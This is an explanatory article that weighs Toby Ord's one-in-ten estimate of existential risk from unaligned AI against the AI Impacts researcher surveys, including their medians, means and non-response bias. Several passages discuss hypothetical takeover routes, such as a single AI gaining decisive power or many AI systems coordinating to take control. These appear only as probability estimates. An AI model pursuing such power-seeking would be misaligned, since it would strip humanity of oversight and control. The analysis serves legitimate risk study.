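# Do expert surveys support Toby Ord's one-in-ten estimate of existential risk from AI?

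## How did Ord reach one in ten, and what part did surveys play?

Toby Ord is a moral philosopher at the University of Oxford who studies existential risk, the possibility that some event will permanently ruin humanity's prospects. In his March 2020 book *The Precipice: Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*, he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. He attributed most of that risk to unaligned artificial intelligence (AI whose goals do not match human values), which he put at about one in ten, compared with one in thirty for engineered pandemics and one in a thousand each for nuclear war and climate change.

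These are Ord's personal estimates, but in discussing AI he also cited a survey of machine-learning researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues conducted in 2016 and published in 2018. Critics have challenged both the survey and the one-in-ten estimate. Their objections to the survey weaken the estimate only to the extent that Ord based it on the survey.

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would qualify, and so would a permanent collapse of civilisation or a permanent dystopia. This breadth matters for AI. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord said he was not claiming AI would kill everyone, since humans might be the most interesting thing such a system had access to. A future in which people lived on but were subject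 to a machine's goals would still count as a catastrophe.

### The calculation

The same interview contains the plainest account of the one in ten. Ord split it into two probabilities. The first is the chance that somebody builds AI more intelligent than humanity within the century (the arrival probability), which he put at about 50%. The second is a conditional probability, the chance of one event on the assumption that another has happened. Here it is the chance that humanity permanently loses control of its future, supposing that such AI exists (the conditional risk). Ord gave humanity an 80% chance of getting through the transition still in charge, which leaves 20% for the bad outcome. The chance of both events together is the product:

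0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or one in ten.

He introduced the split with the words "you can look at my 10% as", which doesn't show whether he reached the figure by multiplying or broke it down afterwards. The book suggests he broke it down afterwards, since he wrote there that his probabilities "aren't simply an encapsulation" of the arguments in its chapters on the risks.

Ord supported the 50% by citing the typical AI expert, who by his account gives about even odds of smarter-than-human AI this century, and a survey of the public with a similar result. He also drew on his own knowledge of the field, as his first degree was in computer science. Because all of these agreed, he thought anyone with a wildly different number had to justify it.

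"About 50%" is a loose reading of the experts' answers in 2016. Grace and colleagues asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), their term for unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Ord reported in the book that respondents on average gave it a 50% chance by 2061. That is almost six decades before the end of the century his estimate covers, so it implies rather more than 50% for the whole period. His footnote gives a much later date, 2138, for a subset of respondents who were asked about occupations instead of tasks. That date falls after the century ends, so it implies less than 50%. Ord did not say that he chose 50% because it lies between the two results, but it is a fair summary of answers this far apart.

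Nothing comparable supports the 20%. Ord began his case for it by comparing humans with other animals. Humans, unlike blackbirds and orangutans, control their own future because of something broadly like human intelligence, including the ability to communicate and work in teams. Building something with more of that intelligence, he argued, would mean giving up what made the human position unique. He then pointed to the people trying to align AI with human values, who "are finding it extremely difficult" and are not very hopeful. His book also cites researchers' difficulties. In the passage that Nautilus published as *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*, he writes that the few researchers working on ways to retain control find the task "far more difficult than anticipated" and are the leading voices of concern.

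This is weak evidence. People who already worry about AI are the most likely to take up alignment research, so the researchers' pessimism may partly reflect who chose the job. They have also tried to solve the problem, which is a reason to listen to them. Either way, Ord was reporting his impression of a small group's mood, which can't be converted into a percentage.

Koehler also objected that people would surely refuse to build AI if it plainly carried a 20% chance of disaster. Ord granted that a very obvious risk might be smaller for this reason, but he doubted that the argument goes far. States knew nuclear arsenals were dangerous and built them anyway, because the danger was part of their strategic value. Some AI developers will think the risk is 50% and others will think it is 2%, and those with the low estimates will be the ones who go ahead, under economic and military pressure. Ord's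 reply is an argument that awareness of a real risk would not eliminate it, but it doesn't help in choosing between 20% and, say, 5%.

The size of Ord's estimate ultimately depends on where he thinks one should start when evidence is scarce. He described a common scientific attitude that a radical claim starts with a tiny probability, which its proponents must work to raise. He preferred what he called the mainstream Bayesian approach, which starts from a prior (the probability that seems reasonable before seeing the detailed evidence) and adjusts it as evidence arrives. For the chance that humans stop being in charge once they are no longer the most intelligent entities, his starting range was "somewhere between 5% and 95%". Multiplying that range by the 50% gives a total between 2.5% and 47.5%, so his published figure is towards the low end of that range.

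He also said that his estimate is an average over a broad distribution of what the true chance might be. The higher possibilities pull such an average up. Someone who thinks the conditional risk is equally likely to be 2% or 38% should report 20%, even though one of those two possibilities is that the danger is small.

*Can Big Government Fend Off Human Extinction* (2020), a hostile review from the Washington Legal Foundation, summed up Ord's argument as "A hunch, a survey of hunches, and some speculation". The summary is rude but roughly accurate, though it is less damaging than it sounds because a lower figure needs a hunch too. Nobody has observed a species hand control to its own more intelligent creation, so a reviewer who thinks the conditional risk is 1% has no more data than Ord.

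### The survey's second appearance

Ord also used the 2016 survey in the book to point out that half the respondents put at least a 5% chance on the long-term effect of such AI being "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". He found this remarkable, and asked in how many other fields the typical leading researcher would think this about the field's ultimate goal.

The passage shows that worry about AI is not a fringe opinion among the people who build it. But Ord got his estimate by multiplying 50% by 20%, and he gave no sign of having averaged the 5% into either figure. Without the respondents' answers about danger, there would be less evidence that others share his worry, but his estimate would be the same. Their answers about arrival dates are more relevant to the estimate, because Ord named them as one of the supports for the 50%.

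### How much precision Ord claimed

In the book, Ord asked readers not to treat his estimates as precise or completely objective. He wrote that the estimates should indicate the right order of magnitude, but that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For unaligned AI, that gives a range of about 3% to 30%. If the arrival probability stays at 50%, the conditional risk would have to range from about 7% to 60%.

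He was relaxed about disagreement well outside the band. On the podcast he said that 2% was "just not all that different" from his number, because in such an uncertain area it takes little evidence to move someone by a factor of five, and because people should do much the same things at 2% as at 10%. In the book he extended the point to a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a hundred. This is reasonable for deciding whether the problem deserves attention, but less so for judging the thesis in the book's title, that humanity is passing through a short period of unsustainable danger. Lowering the AI estimate to 2% reduces Ord's total for existential risk from about 17% to about 9%.

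Koehler noticed that Ord's estimates rise as the risks become less familiar, with AI, the least precedented, at the top. Ord agreed that the connection was strong. We can say that asteroids or natural pandemics are unlikely to wipe out humanity because we have a long record of surviving them, but we have no such record for AI. Ord concluded that a small amount of new evidence could change the high estimates for uncertain risks the most.

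In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Michael Aird (2020) found an uncertainty of only a factor of three surprisingly confident for such a topic. He thought that uncertainty about orders of magnitude might remain appropriate even after years of research. For AI, an estimate of 10% could be too high by a factor of 100 but too low by at most a factor of 10.

The second problem Aird raised is that Ord never states exactly what the entry "unaligned AI" covers. The obvious candidate is a system that does not try to do what its operators want and secretly plans to take power. But a catastrophe could also come from a system that tries to obey and makes a mistake, one that faithfully serves a malicious owner, or one that pursues what people believe they value instead of what they would value on reflection. It could even come from AI that is not an agent and destabilises something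 like nuclear deterrence as a side effect. Ord's chapter concentrates on the power-seeking system, which he called the most plausible route, and then mentions a slow slide into an AI-controlled future and deliberate misuse as "other threats". He may have included these threats in the one in ten, or left them out because they are negligible. If he left them out although they are not negligible, his full estimate of existential risk from AI would be higher than one in ten. This ambiguity makes his estimate harder to compare with answers to a survey question about bad outcomes from AI in general.

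### Fodor's objection and two rival calculations

Later in 2020 the critic James Fodor objected that Ord never explained, in a book of over 400 pages, how he derived his probabilities, so nobody could properly scrutinize them.

This is too strong as a description of the book. Ord wrote there that he starts from the expert community's "something like a one in two chance" that such AI will arrive, and that if it does, people should not be shocked to see it inherit the future, especially given how hard alignment looks. Dividing his one in ten by the one in two gives the 20%. Ord also stated both factors on the podcast, which appeared in the same week as the book. A narrower objection is still serious, because neither the book nor the interview shows how he got from researchers' struggles with alignment and an analogy with orangutans to 20% in particular. Ord's defence was that his knowledge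 of the risks "goes beyond what can be distilled into a few pages". That may well be true, but it doesn't help a reader check the figure.

Fodor made his own estimate by multiplying four probabilities: that AI able to outperform humans in essentially everything will arrive within the century (0.5), that it will gain the power to usurp humanity (0.1), that it will have a reason to do so (0.1), and that it will then wipe humanity out or keep its dominance permanently (0.1). The product is 0.0005, or 0.05%, about 200 times lower than Ord's figure. Fodor warned against taking the numbers very seriously and meant them mainly to show where he and Ord disagree.

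Ord and Fodor give about the same odds that such AI will arrive. Fodor doubted that AI researchers have any special skill at predicting when it will, but he still settled on "roughly as likely as not". Their estimates differ 200-fold entirely because Ord puts the risk if such AI arrives at 20% and Fodor puts it at 0.1%, so even a perfect survey of arrival dates would not narrow the gap.

Fodor based the three low numbers on his views of how people gain power and what an AI would want. Ord had cited Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan as individuals of human-level intelligence who gained a large share of world power. Fodor replied that they succeeded largely by capturing existing institutions and commanding loyalty, which takes a different talent from intellect and is hard to do without a body. He also thought the book assumed an AI that maximises a fixed reward, whereas people often settle for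 good enough and change their aims over a lifetime. If an AI's aims can change too, its rule over humanity might not be permanent.

These points are substantive, but Fodor's arithmetic exaggerates them because it treats his steps as roughly independent, which they are not. An AI that has already acquired the means and the motive to subjugate humanity is unlikely to give up that position in nine cases out of ten.

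Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, made this correction in reply. Taking Fodor's four steps in order, he gave 0.8 to arrival, 0.05 to a single system gaining decisive power, 0.3 to its having the motive, and 0.99 to the loss being permanent, which multiply to about 1.2%. The second figure was low because he expected many AI systems to exist side by side. Shah then said that this was the wrong pathway to measure. He worried instead that a large fraction of the world's AI systems would have reason to take power and would manage it by coordinating. He gave that 0.1, mostly because he saw a 10% chance that they would have the motive and was about 95% confident that they would have the ability. The new product is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.99, or about 8%.

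| Calculation | Arrival probability | Conditional risk | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Fodor | 50% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Shah, one dominant system | 80% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Shah, many systems together | 80% | 10% | 8% |

Shah's 8% loosely supports Ord's estimate, but he reached it with half of Ord's conditional risk and a much higher arrival probability, so the two men agree on the total while disagreeing about both of its parts. The last two rows also give a reason for caution about the method, because one person with one set of background beliefs changed his answer almost sevenfold by describing the route to disaster differently. Fodor was right that explicit steps are easier to criticise than a bare 20%, but they don't guarantee a more accurate number, and a long chain of steps tends to produce a small one.

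### What Ord has said since

In a February 2024 talk called *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord repeated his estimate of one in ten for unaligned AI. He said that his figures were all rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that "none of them have moved that far". Language models are not inherently agents, so the scenario at the centre of his chapter no longer applied directly. They have also read so much human writing that the challenge had shifted from teaching them about human values to making them care about those values. But he thought the race between the largest technology companies would push laboratories into riskier releases, though governments had begun to take the danger seriously. All of these developments mainly affect the conditional risk.

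Ord has since become more specific about when transformative AI might arrive. In July 2026 Ord, by then a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, told Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that his median date was 2038. His 80% interval ran from about three years away to more than a hundred. He defined transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. The full transcript, 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, also includes his estimate of about a 20% chance that it arrives within five years.

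A median of 2038 means that the 50% chance of arrival Ord once gave the book's whole century now falls within its first eighteen years. The top of his interval is a hundred years or more, so he leaves a chance of roughly 10% or more that transformative AI does not come within a century. His arrival probability for the period should therefore now be above 50% and no higher than about 90%. If the conditional risk stayed at 20%, an arrival probability of 80% would make the total risk 16%, and 90% would make it 18%. Those are not Ord's figures, and he rounds so coarsely that a move from 10% to 16% would not show.

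There is also little reason to hold the 20% fixed. The 2026 definition requires AI that could take over the world, so it already includes the power to usurp humanity, which Fodor counted as a separate step. A conditional risk measured from that point would tend to be higher. But Ord also thought that the gradual form of recursive self-improvement now under way, in which AI systems help human researchers build their successors, looked "somewhat safer" than the older picture of a program rewriting itself overnight, because people can watch and correct it. That would tend to lower the conditional risk. If the arrival probability were 85%, a conditional risk of about 12% would bring the total back to one in ten.

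Ord appears not to have published a new estimate of the risk. In 2026 he mentioned a 1% chance of extinction, but only as a hypothetical, to show that even a chance that small amounts to 80 million expected deaths. He also cited a later survey by Grace and colleagues, with more than 2,000 respondents. He used it, as he had used their first survey in his calculation, as evidence about when advanced AI might arrive.

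## What did the surveys find, and how close is it to Ord's figure?

In May and June 2016, Katja Grace of the research organisation AI Impacts and four co-authors tried to survey everyone who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the preprint of the 2018 paper that Ord cites, reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers they contacted responded. To keep the questionnaire to about twelve minutes, the team gave each person a random subset of the questions, so many of the results come from well under 352 people.

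Each respondent forecast HLMI by giving three dates or three probabilities. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached a 10% chance of HLMI after 9 years and a 50% chance after 45, which is where Ord's date of 2061 comes from. Respondents who answered about occupations instead of tasks gave much later dates. Individual forecasts also varied a lot. The average forecast reached 50% after 30 years among researchers who took their first degree in Asia, and after 74 years among those who studied in North America. Seventy-four years from 2016 is 2090, so even the North American group thought HLMI more likely than not before Ord's century was over.

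For their forecasts, respondents had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", which rules out, for example, a war that halts research. Ord attached no such condition to his 50%, so his figure should be a little lower than the survey's forecasts imply.

Grace and her co-authors also asked how HLMI would affect humanity in the long run. Each respondent divided 100% among five outcomes. The median answers were 20% for "extremely good", 25% for "on balance good", 20% for more or less neutral, 10% for "on balance bad" and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The typical researcher was thus fairly hopeful about HLMI but still gave an extremely bad outcome a one in twenty chance.

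Other answers suggest that respondents took the danger seriously but did not think it urgent. The questionnaire included an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, reprinted in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Russell argued that a very capable system will pursue exactly the goal it has, and may completely sacrifice something people care about if the goal leaves it out. Seventy per cent of respondents thought this was at least a moderately important problem. Yet 63% thought it less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in the field, and only about 8% thought it more valuable. Forty-eight per cent wanted society to give safety research in general a higher priority, and about 12% wanted a lower one.

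### Which of Ord's numbers the 5% matches

The survey's 5% is more comparable to Ord's 20% than to his 10%, because the 5% and the 20% answer roughly the same question about how likely disaster is if high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is built. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, a copy of the questionnaire, asks respondents to assume "that HLMI will at some point exist" and then to judge its overall impact "in the long run", with no time limit. On that question, the median researcher's estimate was a quarter of Ord's.

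To compare the survey with his 10%, the 5% has to be multiplied by a chance of arrival. With Ord's own 50%, the result is:

0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, or 2.5%.

The bottom of Ord's factor-of-three range is about 3.3%, so 2.5% falls just outside it. With a conditional risk of 5%, the total would reach the range if the chance of HLMI arriving were about 67%. A group that gives HLMI even odds by 2061 may well think it at least that likely by 2120. But even if HLMI were certain to arrive, the total would be only 5%, half of Ord's 10%.

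Multiplying the medians gives only a rough guide, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. Suppose one researcher puts the chance that HLMI arrives at 90% and the risk if it does at 5%, a second answers 50% and 1%, and a third answers 20% and 20%. The product of the medians, 50% and 5%, is 2.5%, but the researchers' own totals are 4.5%, 0.5% and 4%, with a median of 4%. The survey's outcome medians show the same problem, since they add up to 80% although every respondent's answers had to add up to 100%.

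The 5% and Ord's 20% are also only loosely comparable. "Extremely bad" has no definition beyond its example, so some respondents may have counted disasters from which humanity would recover. Others may have left out a comfortable future controlled by machines, which Ord would count as a catastrophe.

### The 2022 and 2023 rounds

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with 738 respondents, again drawn from NeurIPS and ICML. In October 2023 it expanded the pool to six publication venues and received 2,778 responses. Both surveys included the 2016 question about outcomes, and the median probability for "extremely bad" stayed at 5%.

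The 2022 survey also included two new questions that named extinction, and the 2023 survey added a third. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first asked about future AI advances in general, the second about human inability to control advanced AI, and the third about AI advances "within the next 100 years". Each respondent saw only one of the three, chosen at random. The numbers below come from two versions of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, one from 2024 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues) and one published in a journal in October 2025 (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues).

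| Question | Answers (2022; 2023) | Median (mean), 2022 | Median (mean), 2023 | Gave 10% or more, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 559; 2,704 | 5% (14%) | 5% (9%) | 38% |
| Extinction or similar, from AI advances | 149; 1,321 | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) | 47% |
| Extinction or similar, from inability to control AI | 162; 661 | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) | 51% |
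| Extinction or similar, from AI advances within 100 years | Not asked; 655 | Not asked | 5% (14.4%) | 41% |

The question with the 100-year limit is the closest match to Ord's estimate, which also covers a century. Respondents weren't told to assume that HLMI will exist, so their answers can be compared with his 10% without first multiplying by the probability of HLMI. The phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" is also much closer than "extremely bad" to his definition of an existential catastrophe. However, Ord's 10% is for unaligned AI, while this question covers any way in which AI advances could cause the disaster, including deliberate misuse. The question about inability to control AI fits Ord's category better, but it has no time limit.

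The median researcher answered 5% to the 100-year question, which is half of Ord's figure and well within his factor of three. Ord was more worried than most respondents, 59% of whom gave less than 10%, but he was not an outlier. The middle half of the answers spanned 19.9 percentage points, so about a quarter of respondents gave 20% or more, at least double his figure.

The mean estimate was 14.4% with the time limit and 16.2% without it, so these researchers seem to have placed most of the risk within the coming century.

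Ord's 20% looks more pessimistic against the outcome question. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 10%, and one in ten gave them at least 25%. Somewhere between a tenth and 38% of the researchers were therefore at least as worried as Ord about what happens if HLMI is built. However, the mean was lower when the question assumed that HLMI exists (9%) than when it didn't (14.4%), although that assumption ought to raise the risk. The survey answers therefore can't be split neatly into an arrival probability and a conditional risk, as Ord's 10% can. Some respondents may have thought that weaker AI could also cause a catastrophe.

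The median of 5% is also less solid than its repetition suggests. In 2019, another team asked NeurIPS and ICML authors a similar question, and Grace and colleagues report that the median for "extremely bad" among the 524 participants was 2%. The wording differed, so the lower median may not show a real difference of opinion. Multiplying 2% by Ord's 50% would give a total of 1%.

### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

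In every row of the table the mean is well above the median, and for the 100-year question it is almost three times as high. This is because a probability can't go below zero but can be far above the median. If five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is about 15%. The 60% answer accounts for most of the mean, but the median would be the same if that answer had been 11%.

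On the 2022 outcome question, Grace (2022) reported that 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, while 25% gave it no chance. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) adds that 9% of respondents put the chance at 50% or higher, up from 3% in 2016. That group alone contributed at least 4.5 percentage points of the 14% mean. The same article notes that "median 5%" is often misread as meaning that 5% of researchers expect a catastrophe.

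The mean is closer to Ord's estimate than the median is. On the 100-year question, the mean is 14.4%, about 1.4 times his estimate, and the median is 5%, half his estimate. On the outcome question, the means of 14% and 9% are both below his 20%, but closer to it than the median of 5%. A reader can therefore make the survey seem to support or undercut Ord by choosing which statistic to quote.

The median best describes what a typical researcher believes, and a few extreme answers can't shift it. But someone who wants a single probability and doesn't know which researchers to trust has reason to weight them all equally, which produces the mean. Ord's 10% is also an average, taken over his own uncertainty, so the mean is the fairer comparison if the high answers were carefully considered. Some may not have been, because people sometimes write 50% when they mean that they have no idea. A few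 dozen such answers among 655 would raise the mean by several points.

In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Ord, too, thinks humanity will probably stay in charge.

### How the answers have changed

Respondents' estimates of when HLMI will arrive have changed much more than their estimates of its danger. Respondents in 2016 gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, a little over a year later. The date for the full automation of labour also moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, but only to 2116. ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI came out between those two surveys. Yet the medians on the risk questions did not change, and the share of respondents who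 gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Both 2047 and 2060 fall within the century, so an earlier date for HLMI need not raise a hundred-year risk estimate by much. The earlier date does make Ord's 50% probability of arrival look low, because the average forecast in 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, more than seventy years before his century ends.

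Researchers' views may have changed again since then. Grace led a fourth round in 2024, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, written in 2025, described the results as "coming soon". AI Impacts appears not to have published them by early December 2026, and other writers still rely on the 2023 round. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review from April, cites the 2047 date. In November, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the version of the extinction question with no time limit to 241 language models and compared their answers with the researchers' answers from 2023. The models' 10% matches Ord's number but is weak evidence for it, because such models learn from text in which people discuss estimates like his.

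A new round might find more concern, though the evidence for this is slight. In the 2023 survey, 35% of respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% said the same of faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The surveys asked different questions, so the apparent increase may not be real, and support for slowing down can't be converted into a probability of extinction.

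## Do low response rates distort the answers?

Most of the researchers whom Grace and her colleagues contacted did not respond. The non-response rate was 79% in 2016, 83% in 2022, and 85% in 2023, when AI Impacts had 18,459 working email addresses. If the researchers who did not respond think differently from those who did, the results misrepresent the field's opinion, a problem called non-response bias. Critics suspect that this bias inflates the estimates of danger, because researchers who worry about AI have more reason to spend 15 minutes answering questions about its future.

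### The case against citing the surveys

In January 2024, a commenter called lilly raised this objection on the Effective Altruism Forum, under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a summary of the 2023 results. Lilly argued that many AI researchers are not very concerned about the risks, may not have opened the survey for that reason, and would have answered it differently. In lilly's view, any response rate below about 70% raises this problem. Lilly noted that the medical journal JAMA asks for more than 60% from the surveys it publishes, and the BMJ for more than 65%. Lilly had previously cited AI Impacts' results, but now thought that people should not make a habit of citing flawed work to persuade readers who won't check it.

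Low response rates are normal for surveys of this kind. Answering her critics in an October 2025 FAQ for AI Impacts, Grace cited a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% but an expected rate of only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Other surveys of AI researchers have had lower response rates than hers. O'Donovan and colleagues got 4% in 2025, and *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) got 6.2% with an invitation that mentioned no topic beyond AI. Lilly had already rejected this defence, arguing that few surveys pay respondents as well as Grace's did and that many expert surveys may simply not be very useful. The objection is fair, because low response rates elsewhere don't make the 15% who answered Grace's survey representative.

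### How large could the bias be?

A low response rate distorts the results only if the people who answer hold different views from those who don't. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes two people who didn't take part in the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who email her asking for more work. Refusals like Dietterich's leave sceptics out of the sample and make the estimates of risk too high, whereas refusals like Mitchell's distort the estimates only if busy researchers hold different views from those with time to spare.

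A simple example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 1,000 researchers receive an invitation and 150 answer, which matches the 2023 response rate of 15%. Of the 150, 60 (40%) put the risk of extinction or something similar at 10% or more. If these worried researchers were as likely to answer as the others, about 400 of the original 1,000 are worried, and the survey is right despite its low response rate. If they were twice as likely to answer, the 60 came from a group of 250, of whom 24% replied, and the other 90 came from a group of 750, of whom 12% replied. The true share of worried researchers would then be 25%.

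In general, if *s* is the share among respondents and worried people are *k* times as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share is *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)). With *s* at 40%, this gives:

| Worried researchers' likelihood of answering, compared with others' | True share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds as likely | 50% |
| Equally likely | 40% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 31% |
| Twice as likely | 25% |
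| Three times as likely | 18% |

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, made a rough version of this calculation in reply to lilly. He thought a threefold difference implausible and said that even a twofold one would surprise him, because the invitation had described a survey about progress in AI. The largest gaps between demographic groups were a factor of around 1.5, so he guessed that the true share might be 30% or 50%. He admitted that he had little to go on and asked lilly for evidence about the likely size of the effect. Lilly offered only the impressions of two computer science professors, while Christiano's own impressions of academic opinion matched the survey.

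The journals' thresholds make sense because a high response rate limits how wrong a survey can be. Suppose 150 of 1,000 people respond and about 40% of them are worried. The 850 people who didn't respond could all be worried or all be unworried, so the true share could be anywhere from 6% to 91%. With 600 responses, the range would be 24% to 64%. At a 15% response rate, the survey's credibility depends on other evidence about who didn't respond.

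The 5% median is also more fragile than Christiano's guess suggests. Grace and colleagues report that 58% of respondents in 2023 gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance. If those people were 1.4 times as likely to answer the survey as the rest, slightly fewer than half of all researchers would give 5% or more, and the true median would be below 5%.

### Evidence about the people who stayed away

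After the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues used public sources such as academic websites to compare their respondents with 399 randomly chosen non-respondents. The two groups had studied in much the same regions. Women made up 5% of respondents and 10% of non-respondents. Respondents had spent less time in the field (8.6 years against 11.1) and had fewer citations (an average of 2,741 against 4,528). The paper calls these differences small, which understates the gap in citations, but neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected HLMI.

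The comparison therefore rules out a large bias from gender, region, seniority or citation count. As the team concedes, it can't rule out a bias from anything they did not measure. The trait that matters most here is a researcher's opinion of AI risk, which usually can't be found on a university web page.

The team repeated the exercise in 2023 with 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, so a survey that reached more of them might show slightly less concern, though only about one in ten of the researchers are women. Reaching more people in Asia would have the opposite effect, because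 researchers who took their first degree there expected HLMI sooner and gave higher median estimates of extinction risk. Joshua Blake, another commenter on the forum, wanted the team to give under-represented groups more weight, but he expected the correction to be small.

A more direct method is to follow up with the people who didn't answer. Vincent Müller and the philosopher Nick Bostrom tried this after an earlier survey, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). One prominent sceptic had told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." They chose 28 non-respondents at random, pressed them by personal email, and got three answers. All three expected human-level AI sooner than the mean for their group, which doesn't support the idea that sceptics about AI progress are less likely to respond. But three answers is a very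 small sample, and the 25 who still didn't answer may include the firmest sceptics.

In 2024, Grace gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they hadn't taken part. Only 12 people out of tens of thousands used it. Two of them said they feared the consequences of such research, including advocacy for slowing AI down. Grace inferred that objections of this kind might account for about 10% of non-respondents, though she doubted the figure was that high. If 10% of the non-respondents in 2023 didn't respond because they thought the danger negligible, and the rest resembled the respondents, the share giving "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance would fall from 38% to 35%.

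### Did worried researchers know what they were signing up for?

The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. This removes the most obvious reason why worried researchers would be more likely to respond. Some could still have recognised the organisers' names or followed the links to earlier rounds.

People who choose to attend an event about the danger can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, using a question adapted from Grace's. The median answer before the event was around 50%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. Self-selection probably explains only part of this gap, because the audience came from a different population and answered a slightly different question more than two years later.

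A few researchers did see some of the questions before deciding whether to answer. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey but left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Even if all of them left because they thought the danger negligible, adding them to the 2,778 respondents would lower the 38% only to about 32%.

Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, and on average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Sceptics therefore did not quit in large numbers when they reached the questions about extinction. But the completion rate does not cover people who never opened the email, and it was much lower in 2022, at 73%.

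Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median answer to the extinction questions was 5%, the same as the whole group's. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to fill in a long questionnaire out of passion for it, so committed safety researchers can't be the source of the 5%. Such researchers are also too few to account for it, since only 10.3% of respondents had given the subject "a great deal" of thought. Even if all of that 10.3% answered 5% or above on the "extremely bad" outcome, removing them would still leave 53% of the remaining respondents at 5% or above.

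This check can't detect missing sceptics like Dietterich, who has thought about the matter and refuses to take part, because their absence doesn't affect the answers of people who have thought about it very little. Within that group, those inclined to find AI alarming may also have been more likely to open an email about its future. A modest effect of this kind seems quite possible. If they were 1.4 times as likely to respond as the others, correcting for it would be enough to bring the median below 5%.

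More respondents would not solve the problem, since a sample of thousands can be skewed in the same way as a sample of hundreds. AI Impacts has now released headline results from the 2024 round in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but we can't tell from the number of respondents who chose not to respond.

Grace concedes in her FAQ that non-response bias is hard to eliminate, and she suggests paying some respondents much more than the usual $50 to estimate its effect. If a randomly chosen group were paid enough to raise its response rate to 60%, and its answers matched everyone else's, the objection would be much weaker. If the reluctant researchers were less worried, Grace could use the difference to work out how much to correct the results.

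Lilly had proposed a version of this in 2024, with 4,000 invitations and $100 for each person who answered. At a 30% response rate that would cost $120,000, less than the roughly $138,000 that AI Impacts paid its respondents in 2023. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, thought both sums small, while Will Aldred reckoned that the survey cost two or three times as much as a typical project of its type. Grace replied that she had already tried $100 and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". Lilly found this hard to believe. In a 2023 pilot, researchers who were offered $50 responded at a substantially higher rate than those who were offered nothing, so money has some effect. But AI researchers are well paid, and those who don't respond may need to be offered far more than $100.

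### The organisers' funding

Scientific American also reported complaints about the surveys' funding. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and increasingly treats AI as an existential threat. Some researchers suspected that these links had influenced the questions about extinction. Grace told the magazine that the complaint was "probably hard to head off", and pointed out that she had written an article on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. In the FAQ she adds that this work has been easy to fund, so there is little incentive to please any funder, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias.

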